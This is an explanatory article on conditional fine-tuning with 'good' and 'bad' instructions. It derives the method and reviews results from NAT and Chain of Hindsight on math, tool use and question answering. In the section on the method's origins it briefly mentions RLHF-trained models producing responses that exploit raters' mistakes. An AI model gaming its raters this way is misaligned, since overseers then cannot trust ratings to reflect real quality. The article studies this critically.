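# Steering a language model with quality instructions learned from good and bad responses

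## What the method is and why an added instruction can change quality

Conditional fine-tuning trains a language model on good and bad responses together. Each training response comes with a short instruction that identifies its kind, such as "generate a good response" or "generate a bad response". After training, the developer adds the instruction for good responses to every prompt. The method uses bad responses that developers would otherwise throw away, and it needs no reinforcement learning. How much the bad responses help, and how much of any gain is due to the instruction, varies between experiments.

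### Prompts, tokens and the loss

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The text that the user supplies is the prompt, x, and the text that the model adds is the response, y. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

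p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next in a text get higher probability. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over the text. Pretraining uses a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same procedure on a smaller set of prompts, each with a response for the model to imitate. According to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), models are usually trained on examples marked as bad only in the last stage, if at all.

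During fine-tuning, developers often compute the loss on the response tokens alone. The prompt still influences every prediction, but the model gets no correction for failing to predict the prompt itself:

loss = − Σ mₜ · log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here z is the prompt and response joined together, and mₜ is 1 for a response token and 0 for any other. This mask matters for conditional fine-tuning because the instruction is part of the prompt. The model has to learn what kind of text follows "generate a bad response", but it doesn't need to learn to write those words. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) uses training texts that contain the markers "Good" and "Bad", but leaves the markers out of the loss because training the model to predict them made its output worse.

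### The three steps

1. Collect responses to a set of prompts and label each one good or bad. The labels can come from human raters, an answer key or an automatic classifier.
2. Add to each prompt the instruction that matches its response, and fine-tune the model on all of these tagged examples.
3. At use time, add the good instruction to every prompt. This is forcing the instruction.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, use about the plainest version there is. Their responses are attempts to solve problems with tools such as a calculator, and a comparison with the known answer supplies the label. In one of their problems, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. A failed attempt in their data multiplies 50 by 60 by 12 and arrives at 36,000 dollars. Put beside a correct attempt, written here for comparison, it gives two tagged examples:

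| Prompt with its instruction | Response |
|---|---|
| Weng earns 12 dollars an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes? Please generate a solution that correctly answers the question. | 50 minutes is 50/60 of an hour, and 50/60 × 12 = 10. She earns 10 dollars. |
| Weng earns 12 dollars an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes? Please generate a solution that incorrectly answers the question. | 50 × 60 × 12 = 36,000. She earns 36,000 dollars. |

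The two prompts differ in a single word. A model that ignores this word has to split its probability between the two responses, which increases its loss, so training pushes the model to use the word. A prompt doesn't need both a good and a bad response, so training can still use failed attempts at a problem nobody has solved. Some developers replace the words of the instruction with a control token, a special symbol that has no meaning to the model before training.

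### How this differs from asking for a good answer

The effect of adding "please answer correctly" to a chatbot prompt depends on what the model learned about such phrases in its earlier training, where nobody arranged for them to appear before correct answers. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes ordinary prompts as only "a rough guide or starting point" for the text that follows. The quality of the prompt also affects a plain model's output. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model given badly written code to continue is likely to produce more badly written code, even when the user wants good code.

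Both remarks concern models without much training in following requests, whereas a current chatbot will respond to a request for care to some degree. Conditional fine-tuning changes the basis for that response by teaching the model to associate the good instruction with the responses that this labelling process marked as good, and the bad instruction with the rest. The wording may help early in training, since a model already has some idea of what "incorrectly" means, but the labels determine what each instruction means to the model by the end.

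### Where the idea came from

Similar methods exist in text generation and in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters, on texts that each began with a control code naming their source or type. Some codes included quality ratings: "Reviews" with a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and with 1.0 a complaint about a flimsy case. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea to games and simulated robots. They trained a model to predict actions from past situations and the total reward still to come, then entered a high reward when using it. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied the idea to text again. They scored a model's own samples, sorted them by score into five groups, gave each group a reward token, fine-tuned the model on all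 five, sampled again with the top group's token in front, and repeated the process. In debates about AI alignment, defenders of conditioning on ratings have since argued for it over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human preferences and then optimizes the language model against it. RLHF pushes towards whatever scores highest, including responses that exploit the raters' mistakes, and it tends to eliminate variety. Conditioning on a good but attainable rating aims to reproduce the whole range of responses that earn such a rating. Its defenders concede that predicting this range is harder than finding one response that scores well, and that conditioning still exploits raters somewhat.

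### What the model learns under each instruction

Take one prompt x and the pool of responses that the training data came from. Let p(y | x) be the probability of response y in that pool before anyone has looked at the labels, and p(good | x, y) the chance that the labelling process calls y good. The probability of drawing a response that is both y and good can be worked out in two orders, response first or label first, and the results must agree:

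p(y | x) · p(good | x, y) = p(good | x) · p(y | x, good)

Dividing by p(good | x), the overall share of good responses to this prompt, gives Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

Fine-tuning leads to this distribution because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and p(y | x, good) is the frequency of y among responses to x that come after the good instruction. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same expression for models that choose actions, assuming unlimited training data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a version for numerical scores instead of two labels.

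The formula multiplies the ordinary probability of each response by a factor. The factor is above 1 for responses with a better than average chance of a good label and below 1 for the others. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers:

| Answer | Ordinary probability | Chance of a good rating | Probability under the good instruction | Probability under the bad instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
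| A | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.278 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
| Expected chance of a good rating | 0.46 | | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The overall share of good ratings is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.46. Under the good instruction, the probability of answer C rises from 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.9 / 0.46 = 0.391, and answer A falls from the most likely answer to the least likely. An answer drawn under this instruction has a 0.70 chance of being rated good.

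For the bad instruction, the calculation uses the chances of a bad rating (0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1) instead of the chances of a good one, and divides by 0.54. Answer A then gets two thirds of the probability, and the expected chance of a good rating drops to 0.26. Averaging the two conditions, weighted by how common each label is, gives the original 0.46 (0.46 × 0.70 + 0.54 × 0.26 = 0.46). Untagged mixing, the baseline that trains on good and bad responses together without labeling them, would also learn this average.

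The instruction raises the expected chance of a good rating by the variance of that chance across answers divided by its mean, which here is 0.110 / 0.46 = 0.24. The gain comes from differences in quality between answers, so if all four had the same chance of a good rating, the variance would be zero and the instruction would have no effect.

The formula also holds token by token, which is how the model actually uses it:

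p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, good) = p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · p(good | x, y₁…yₜ) / p(good | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The factor now compares the chance of a good label after the new token with the chance before it. From the first word, the good instruction raises the probability of openings that tend to lead to good responses.

### Reweighting has limits

A response with zero ordinary probability keeps zero probability under the good instruction, because the formula only multiplies. Since the chance of a good rating can't exceed 1, no answer in the example can gain more than 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2 times its ordinary probability. The reweighted distribution therefore earns fewer good ratings than always giving answer C or D, which would earn one 90% of the time. Pure reward maximization would lead to always giving C or D, but with one particular reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, reward maximization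 arrives at exactly the reweighted distribution. Guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the two conditions when the model is used, can push further toward C and D.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which this shortfall is large. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, and the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Conditioning on success gives each action a probability of one half. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always choosing the first action would raise it to 90%.

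A related limit applies when quality depends on several steps in a row. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, says the central limitation of Decision Transformers is their difficulty with "trajectory stitching", which means combining the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. The token-by-token formula suggests that the problem should carry over to text, because the chance of a good label after a given opening assumes that the ordinary model writes the rest. If the model usually gets the second half of an elegant proof wrong, the elegant opening rarely leads to a good label, so the good instruction steers the model away from it.

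The distribution p(y | x) describes the responses in the training data, which another model may have written. Wang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on attempts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In such a case, part of any improvement can come from imitating a stronger model, and that part would occur without any added instruction.

### Wrong labels go straight in

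The term p(good | x, y) is the chance that the labelling process labels the response good, whether or not the response deserves it. If the chances in the table are the true quality of the four answers, and a careless rater flips a fifth of all labels at random, the expected quality under the good instruction falls from 0.70 to 0.60. That is still well above the 0.46 expected without the instruction.

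A consistent bias in the ratings does more damage. Suppose answer A is wrong but sounds confident, and the rater approves it with probability 0.8 when the correct value is 0.1. The good instruction then raises the probability of A, the worst of the four answers, from 0.40 to 0.43. Expected quality ends at 0.47, so nearly all of the gain is lost. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their own system inherits the biases of the commercial toxicity classifier that supplied its scores.

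Labels based on outcomes have their own weakness, because a good outcome can come from luck. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, while a gamble occasionally gives 1 and otherwise gives nothing. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles, because only the gamble ever gave exactly that reward. Similarly, a written solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. If it is labeled good because its answer matches the key, the model learns the faulty reasoning along with the answer.

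### The comparison with good-only training

The obvious alternative is good-only training, which discards the bad responses and fine-tunes on the good ones. If both methods start from the same labelled responses, the loss of conditional fine-tuning splits into two sums:

loss = − Σ(good examples) log p(y | x, good) − Σ(bad examples) log p(y | x, bad)

The first sum is the loss of good-only training, apart from the few extra words in the prompt. A model with unlimited capacity could minimize each sum independently, and with unlimited data both methods would learn the same distribution, p(y | x, good), so the bad examples would contribute nothing. In the four-answer example, good-only training also reaches 0.70.

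Any advantage over good-only training must therefore come from what the two conditions share when data is limited. They share nearly all of the model's parameters, so a model short of examples can still learn from the failed babysitting solution how to set out a calculation and end with an answer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the point formally for reinforcement learning. Conditioning learns from all the examples, including the nine-tenths that training on only the top tenth would discard. But the conditioned model has the harder task of representing behaviour at every level of quality, which can reduce the benefit.

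Chen and colleagues tested this comparison directly, and their results fit the theory fairly well. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, conditioning averaged 56.1 points and training on the best 10% averaged 56.7, against 39.5 for training on everything without conditioning. Distinguishing good data from bad therefore mattered a great deal on these tasks, but keeping the bad data made little difference. The results differed on Atari video games, where they used only 1% of the available data. In Pong, conditioning scored 106.1 and training on the best 10% scored 2.5.

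Most of that last gap came from having ten times as many examples. Untagged training on all the Pong data scored 85.2, and adding the reward signal raised the score by about 21 points. In the game Qbert, untagged training scored slightly higher than conditioning, 17.3 to 15.4, with large variation between runs. Showing that the instruction has an effect therefore requires a comparison with untagged training on all the data, as well as with good-only training.

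Conditioning may not have an advantage over training on successes alone even when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a small puzzle where an agent must pick up a key and later open a door. With 1,000 random attempts as training data, conditioning solved 71.8% of episodes and training on the successes alone solved 69.9%. With 10,000 attempts, they solved 94.6% and 95.1%. The failed attempts seem to have added little to what could be learned from the successes.

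For text, Lu and colleagues trained a version of their system on only the best-scoring fifth of its samples. Its text was less toxic than the full version's, with the most toxic of several samples scoring 0.115 on average, against 0.194. But the writing got worse. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to another language model, rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the measure of variety in word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the sentences in the top group. Here the lower-scoring samples seem to have kept the writing fluent and varied but made it somewhat more toxic.

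Bad examples may also help show what separates good responses from bad ones. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* reports that, during one critical phase of training, each extra bad example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an extra good one, and that plausible near misses helped most. The paper did not test opposing instructions, so it supports only the general idea that models can learn from wrong answers.

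The same sharing can also do harm. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed passwords to a small model only in examples that penalized it for producing them, yet the model guessed them 13% more often than chance. Roger designed the setup to bring out this effect and used penalties, whereas conditional fine-tuning uses instructions. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to produce text from examples meant to discourage that text.

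The label can also make little difference. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes a model trained to generate whole chat sessions, both successful and failed, and to predict only at the end whether the session had succeeded. Training on both kinds gave worse results than training on successes alone. One suggested reason was that the model blended the two, since nothing at the start of a session indicated which kind would follow. By the formula, a success or failure label at the start should have fixed this, but the labelled model performed about the same as the unlabelled one.

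## Correct and incorrect solutions: learning from failed attempts with tools

Conditional fine-tuning suits problems with known answers, because a program can label any number of attempts. The babysitting problem comes from an experiment of this kind, reported in two versions. *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as negative-aware training. The conference version, *NAT* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), added new runs and more models. Both versions include two baselines, training on correct attempts only and training on correct and incorrect attempts mixed without tags, so readers can estimate the effect of the instruction itself.

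### From attempts to tagged examples

The models in these experiments are agents, meaning they solve a problem over several rounds and can use a tool. In each round, the model writes a "thought", which is a piece of reasoning, and an "action", such as a calculation to run. A program carries out the action and returns the result. The rounds continue until the model gives a final answer. The tool is a calculator for math problems and Google search for factual questions.

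GPT-3.5 attempted each of about 7,000 school math problems from the GSM8K training set three times, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Temperature controls how random the output is. About 9,000 attempts reached the right answer and about 12,000 didn't. GPT-3.5 failed all three attempts on about 2,000 of the problems.

More attempts would have produced few new successes. Wang and colleagues report in the 2025 version that the first round solved 3,233 problems, the second another 1,344 and the third only 523. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the third round added just 170 to the 1,950 already solved. They estimate that even an unlimited budget would leave at least 40% of those questions unsolved.

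Wang and colleagues tagged the attempts with the "correctly" and "incorrectly" requests from the babysitting example and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). They computed the loss only on the thoughts and actions. At test time they always used the "correctly" request. They scored the models by average accuracy on four sets of math problems: the GSM8K test set, ASDiv, SVAMP and MultiArith.

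### What the failures add and what the instruction adds

The main experiment combined 2,000 or 5,000 successful attempts with 10,000 failed ones. Good-only training used the successes alone.

| Model and number of successes | Good-only | Untagged mixing | Tagged | Change from adding failures | Change from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.90 | 63.39 | 64.64 | +7.49 | +1.25 |
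| 7B, 5,000 | 64.17 | 64.95 | 67.42 | +0.78 | +2.47 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.18 | 66.53 | 67.74 | +1.35 | +1.21 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.76 | 69.10 | 71.28 | −1.66 | +2.18 |

The largest improvement over good-only training is 8.74 points, for the 7B model with 2,000 successes, and only a seventh of it comes from the instruction. The instruction adds a fairly steady 1.2 to 2.5 points, while the effect of adding failures ranges from a large gain to a loss. For the 13B model with 5,000 successes, adding unlabelled failures lowers the score, but including the instruction raises it to half a point above good-only training. Good-only training still scores higher on two of the four test sets, GSM8K and ASDiv.

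The comparison between tagged and untagged training seems to isolate the effect of the tags. In the sample outputs, the untagged prompt ends with a neutral request to generate a solution path, and the tagged prompt asks for a correct one. The comparison with good-only training is less controlled because the amount of training also differs. Every model went through its data twice in batches of 64, so 2,000 successes gave about 63 parameter updates, and adding 10,000 failures raised this to 375. Some of the 7.49 points could therefore come from longer training.

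Failures help most when successes are scarce. For the 7B model, the total gain over good-only training falls from 8.74 points with 2,000 successes to 3.25 with 5,000, and for the 13B model it falls from 2.56 to 0.52. Adding 3,000 more successes to good-only training raised the 7B model's average by 8.27 points, so 10,000 tagged failures helped about as much as 3,000 more successes. For the 13B model, the extra successes added 5.58 points and the failures added less than half of that. With the number of successes fixed, adding more failures stopped helping at about 11,000.

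Later runs show the same pattern. In the 2025 version, with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data, the 7B model averaged 50.98 with good-only training, 54.85 with untagged mixing and 55.87 with tags. Without tools, when the model only writes out its reasoning, the corresponding averages were 52.69, 58.45 and 59.37. In both cases, the tags add about one point over untagged mixing.

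The 2025 version also compares the method with reinforcement learning (51.11) and with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (49.64). Both scored close to good-only training. Wang and colleagues gave these two methods only the problems and answers and let them generate their own attempts, while the tagged model learned from GPT-3.5's attempts. The difference in scores may therefore come as much from the source of the attempts as from the training method. Chain of Hindsight, which puts a good and a bad response into one training text, scored 50.12.

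Results for other models lack an untagged baseline, so they don't isolate the instruction's effect. Tagged training beat good-only training by 9.65 points for a DeepSeek model, 17.15 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 1.96 for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion. The Llama 3 gain is measured against a strangely weak baseline. After good-only training, Llama 3 solved 18% of GSM8K, while the older Llama 2 solved 29%. Qwen2.5 started at 77.86 and had less room to improve. On ToolBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks that require software tools, the average pass rate rose from 34.13% to 37.27%, though the pass rate fell in two of the six categories.

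Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, ran a similar experiment, also without an untagged baseline. They put "[CORRECT RATIONALE]" or "[INCORRECT RATIONALE]" before written solutions and fine-tuned two Flan-T5 models, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 14.28% to 18.36%, and the larger one's from 23.81% to 24.29%. Gains on two other math sets were between 3 and 6 points. The correct solutions were curated reference solutions and the incorrect ones were written by Google's PaLM 2, so the markers distinguished the source of a solution as well as its correctness.

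### Question answering and two grades of failure

Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on HotpotQA. For HotpotQA they measured how often answers exactly matched the known answer, as well as F1, a score for partial overlap in words. They also tried a variant with two bad instructions, one for failures with an F1 below 0.4 and another for failures that scored higher.

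| Test | Model | Good-only | Untagged mixing | Tagged | Tagged, two grades of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, accuracy | 7B | 55.40 | 62.40 | 65.80 | |
| | 13B | 53.40 | 61.80 | 64.60 | |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 7B | 27.44 | 28.04 | 28.80 | 29.76 |
| | 13B | 27.04 | 28.24 | 28.44 | 29.60 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 7B | 36.41 | 40.96 | 41.37 | 42.51 |
| | 13B | 36.95 | 42.47 | 42.45 | 43.29 |

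The instruction has its largest effect on StrategyQA, 3.4 points at 7B and 2.8 at 13B. The gain from untagged mixing is more surprising, because a failed attempt at a yes-or-no question ends with the opposite of the correct answer. Adding 500 such attempts to 1,000 successes still raised accuracy by 7 points or more over good-only training, which had left the models only slightly better than chance. The models must have learned something other than the final answers, such as how to search and how to reason from the results.

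On HotpotQA, tagging all failures with a single bad instruction improves little on mixing them in untagged, and it doesn't improve F1 at all for the 13B model. Splitting the failures into two grades adds about a point on both measures. Since the tags on failures don't change the loss on successes, this benefit has to come through the shared parameters. The finer grading also made more failures usable, with performance peaking at 1,000 failures instead of 500. Wang and colleagues had already removed attempts that scored zero or never reached an answer, so even the worse grade contained partly correct answers.

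### Other wordings and the missing test

If the labels determine what an instruction means to the model, the wording should hardly matter. Wang and colleagues tested this on math with five pairs of instructions:

| Wording for successes / for failures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated random strings | 64.04 |
| "Good" / "bad" | 63.91 |
| "Correct" / "incorrect" | 63.55 |
| "Incorrect" / "correct" | 63.33 |
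| "A" / "B" | 63.15 |

The random strings did best, and swapping the meanings of "correct" and "incorrect" lowered the score by 0.2 points. The test prompt always includes the instruction that marked successful attempts in training, so it asked the swapped model for incorrect solutions, yet the model solved almost as many problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, regardless of the wording.

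The same table makes the size of that benefit less certain. The paper doesn't give the model size or amount of data for this test, but the scores resemble those of the 7B model with 2,000 successes. If that was the setting, two of the five pairs did slightly worse than untagged mixing, which scored 63.39, and the ordinary pair scored a point less than in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues mention averaging over repeated runs only for HotpotQA, so a one-point difference in a single comparison of math averages could easily be chance. The better evidence is that the instruction helped in all six math comparisons with an untagged baseline.

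Neither version reports a test under the bad instruction. The swapped pair doesn't substitute for one, because the word "incorrect" marked successes during its training. A sharp drop in accuracy under the bad instruction would have shown that the model had learned two clearly different ways of answering. Without that test, the only evidence of how well it distinguishes them is indirect and comes from its mistakes with the calculator.

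### Bad habits that the instruction only partly contains

Failed attempts contain more faulty tool calls than successful ones, for instance a request that the calculator can't parse. The rate was 4.01% in the successes and 15.33% in the mixture used for tagged and untagged training. Wang and colleagues then counted faulty calls by the 7B models on the GSM8K test set:

| Training | Accuracy | Faulty tool calls | Average number of steps |
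|---|---|---|---|
| Good-only | 35.63% | 3.58% | 3.12 |
| Untagged mixing | 44.43% | 10.47% | 3.92 |
| Tagged | 46.93% | 7.90% | 3.71 |

Adding failed attempts to the training data made the models worse at using the calculator but more accurate overall, so the improvement must come from their reasoning. One published example is to find the weight of a 200-foot redwood whose 10-foot sections each weighed 400 pounds before termites ate 30% of the wood. The good-only model multiplied 200 by 10 instead of dividing, and answered 560,000 pounds. The untagged model sent the calculator the phrase "30% of 400 pounds per foot", which returned an error. The tagged model calculated 280 pounds per section and correctly answered 5,600 pounds.

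With enough data and capacity, the rate of faulty calls under the good instruction would return to about 3.6%, the rate with good-only training. The instruction removed a little over a third of the extra errors. The rest still appeared under the good instruction, presumably because they transferred through the same shared parameters as the useful reasoning.

The benefit of training on failed attempts is also limited. Wang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 successful attempts and a growing number of failures, then measured how well the models predicted 100 held-out successes. Predictions improved as failures were added, so the models were learning something about success from failure. But the improvement leveled off well short of what training on 4,000 or 5,000 successes achieved.

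### When failures do harm

The failures in the main experiment came from the stronger GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues replaced them with 10,000 failures from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and kept the instructions. With 2,000 successes, average accuracy fell to 52.74, below the 55.90 of good-only training. With 5,000 successes, it fell from 64.17 to 57.97. Labelling these attempts as incorrect did not prevent the drop. Because these models received just as many updates, the result also makes longer training a less likely explanation for the earlier gains.

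Wang and colleagues don't establish which property of the GPT-3.5 failures made them useful. The failures may have been closer to correct, or better written by a model worth imitating. In the 2025 version, the researchers concede that they found no clear measure that separates useful failures from harmful ones, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which kind a data set contains.

Other work on agents suggests that a single label for a whole attempt is too coarse. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) object that negative-aware training treats every action in a failed attempt as bad. In WebShop, a simulated online store, they found failed attempts by GPT models that contained skills their smaller model lacked. In one, the shopper wanted a black wall lamp, and the model clicked on a table lamp, then corrected the mistake by going back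 to the search results, which was the right action even though the attempt failed.

Lan and colleagues find such moves by starting the smaller model from points partway through a failed attempt. If it can finish the task from there, they count the earlier actions as helpful and train only on those. This raised the success rate in WebShop to 62%, compared with 53.6% for repeated training on whole successful attempts. The method needs an environment that can restart from any point, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on the real web.

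*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps the failed attempt whole and changes the request. For example, an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds none under the price limit has failed its task, but its work would be a good answer to a different request. Ding had language models write such requests and then trained on each one paired with its attempt. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this beat training on successes by about 8 points and training on the same failures without new requests by 12 to 13, so raw failures were worse than successes alone. Putting "the following attempt failed" in front of the raw failures improved results by only 0.4 to 0.8 points across WebArena and ToolBench. This small effect is in line with the one or two points in the math experiments, although Ding marked only the failures, which is a weaker scheme than using two opposing instructions.

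### Why near misses teach more than crude errors

A nearly correct solution could help a model learn because it contains many correct steps to imitate and shows where a plausible solution goes wrong. Recent studies provide evidence for both reasons, although none uses opposing instructions.

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* makes the strongest case for contrast. It varied the wrong answers while keeping the questions fixed. The study trained one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the option with the largest difference in log-probability between the two copies. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, a wrong training answer could be "salt water", an answer to some other science question, or an unrelated phrase such as "is playing the piano". Accuracy on the science test was 66% with right answers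 alone, 70% when the second copy was trained on unrelated phrases, and 81% when it was trained on plausible wrong answers. Training on right answers had barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones, so the second copy could help most with those.

This setup favours near misses because the model has to reject plausible wrong options in the test. At test time, the setup also uses the model trained on wrong answers, whereas forcing the good instruction doesn't.

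Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write math solutions that were wrong but read well, by rewarding incorrect final answers together with coherent reasoning and proper format. They used these plausible solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, starting from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the average score over seven benchmarks was 32.14 before DPO, 32.69 after DPO with the plausible solutions, and 28.28 after DPO with ordinary rejected solutions. The order was the same for two other models, with smaller differences. The plausible solutions raised scores by only about half a point or less, so their main advantage was avoiding the drop that came with ordinary ones. Their errors were mostly a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise orderly argument, whereas the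 ordinary solutions tended to have visible gaps in logic.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, argue for imitating failed attempts. They fine-tuned models on either successful or failed reasoning by Qwen3-8B, with no tags. After training on math, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored about the same on math tests either way (53.51 and 53.48), but on general reasoning it scored 66.19 when trained on failures and 51.44 when trained on successes. They attribute this gap to the valid intermediate steps and more varied reasoning in the failures.

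Many of the 3,660 failed math solutions may have been correct. The paper's error breakdown puts 2,599 of them under "evaluation system", a category that covers wrong answer keys and answers the grading program misread. In the second data set, of general knowledge questions, under a quarter of the failures fall in that category, and the results are more modest. Compared with learning from successes, learning from those failures lowered the same model's score by 2.8 points on general reasoning and raised it by 3.6 on math.

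The gains from negative-aware training probably come more from imitation than from contrast between good and bad attempts. Untagged mixing doesn't mark which attempts are wrong, yet it still produced most of the gain when successes were scarce. If imitation is the main cause, a near miss by GPT-3.5 would help because most of it is sound, and a crude failure would hurt because it contains little worth copying. The two-grade variant on HotpotQA suggests that contrast also plays some role. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing near misses and crude errors from the same model, with and without the instructions.

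## Better and worse answers in one sequence: Chain of Hindsight

In the math experiments, each training example held a single attempt, either failed or successful. Chain of Hindsight puts a worse and a better response into one text. Liu and colleagues developed it for summaries and chat, where no answer key exists and the labels come from people who chose the better of two responses.

### How the training text is built

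Chain of Hindsight includes an example in which the question is how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old. The training text opens with the question, followed by "Bad:" and the answer that raters rejected, then "Good:" and the answer they preferred. The model learns to predict the preferred answer with the rejected one in its context. When the model is used, the developer adds only the positive phrase, here "Good:", to the prompt, without a rejected answer.

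"Bad" and "Good" are the shortest of these phrases. The paper lists about two dozen templates, and the training program picks one at random for each pair. Some refer to the task ("a good summary is", "a worse summary is") and others to the speaker ("you are a helpful assistant", "you are an unhelpful assistant"). A few are close to "generate a good response", such as "let's generate a good answer", which is paired with "let's generate a worse answer". Most templates exist in both orders, so the preferred answer sometimes comes first. One template puts "bad" before the preferred answer and "good" before the rejected one, presumably by mistake.

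For a text with the bad answer first, the loss is

loss = − log p(y_bad | x, "Bad:") − log p(y_good | x, "Bad:", y_bad, "Good:")

with no term for the phrases themselves. That is how the paper's formula reads, but another passage describes averaging the loss over the last answer only, which would leave just the second term. The difference matters at use time. If both answers count, the texts with the good answer first train the model on exactly the prompt it will get later, a question followed directly by "Good:". If only the last answer counts, this prompt never occurs in training, and the model has to generalize from good answers that followed bad ones.

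Putting two answers in one text also lets a model lower its loss by copying words from the first answer into the second, without learning what makes one better. Copying works because the two conversations in a pair are often very similar, particularly in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, one of the training sources. To discourage it, Liu and colleagues randomly hid between 0% and 5% of the earlier tokens during training, which still left at least 95% available to copy. The paper reports no run without this masking, so its effect is unknown.

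Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts can damage a model's other abilities. To prevent this, Chain of Hindsight adds the ordinary pretraining loss on the Pile, a large public collection of general text, using four general texts for every text with feedback. Good-only training had the same added loss, and neither method did noticeable damage. On 22 standard tests, with no worked examples in the prompt, the original GPT-J model averaged 40.60, good-only training 40.54 and Chain of Hindsight 40.95. Most of Chain of Hindsight's small increase came from one test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, where the score rose from 36.5 to 42.8.

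### What the visible bad answer could add

Bayes' rule gives some idea of what the model can learn from the pair. Suppose both answers to a prompt come independently from the same pool. Exactly half of the answers then carry the good label, so a single good instruction multiplies an answer's ordinary probability by p(good | x, y) / 0.5, which is at most 2.

When the first answer, y₁, is visible and carries the bad label, the model learns a different distribution for the second:

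p(y | x, y₁, better) = p(y | x) · p(y beats y₁) / p(a random answer beats y₁)

The factor stays close to 1 when y₁ is poor, because almost any answer is better. If only a fifth of answers beat y₁, an answer that reliably does so becomes five times as likely as usual. So the model can, in principle, learn to improve on whatever answer is already in the text.

When the model is used, however, the prompt contains no earlier answer. With unlimited data and capacity, and with both answers counted in the loss, prompting with "Good:" alone would produce the same distribution as conditional fine-tuning with one answer per example. Any advantage has to come from the parameters shared between answering with an earlier answer in the prompt and answering without one. Seeing both answers together might, for instance, make it easier to learn which features raters care about.

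Because it trains on pairs, Chain of Hindsight can't use a bad answer without a better one to put beside it. Its training texts are also longer, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation because training then takes more compute.

### What the raters preferred

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and models from Meta's OPT family. They trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the Anthropic dialogues and 19,578 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project. They then hired 75 people to compare outputs two at a time, with ties allowed. Raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness.

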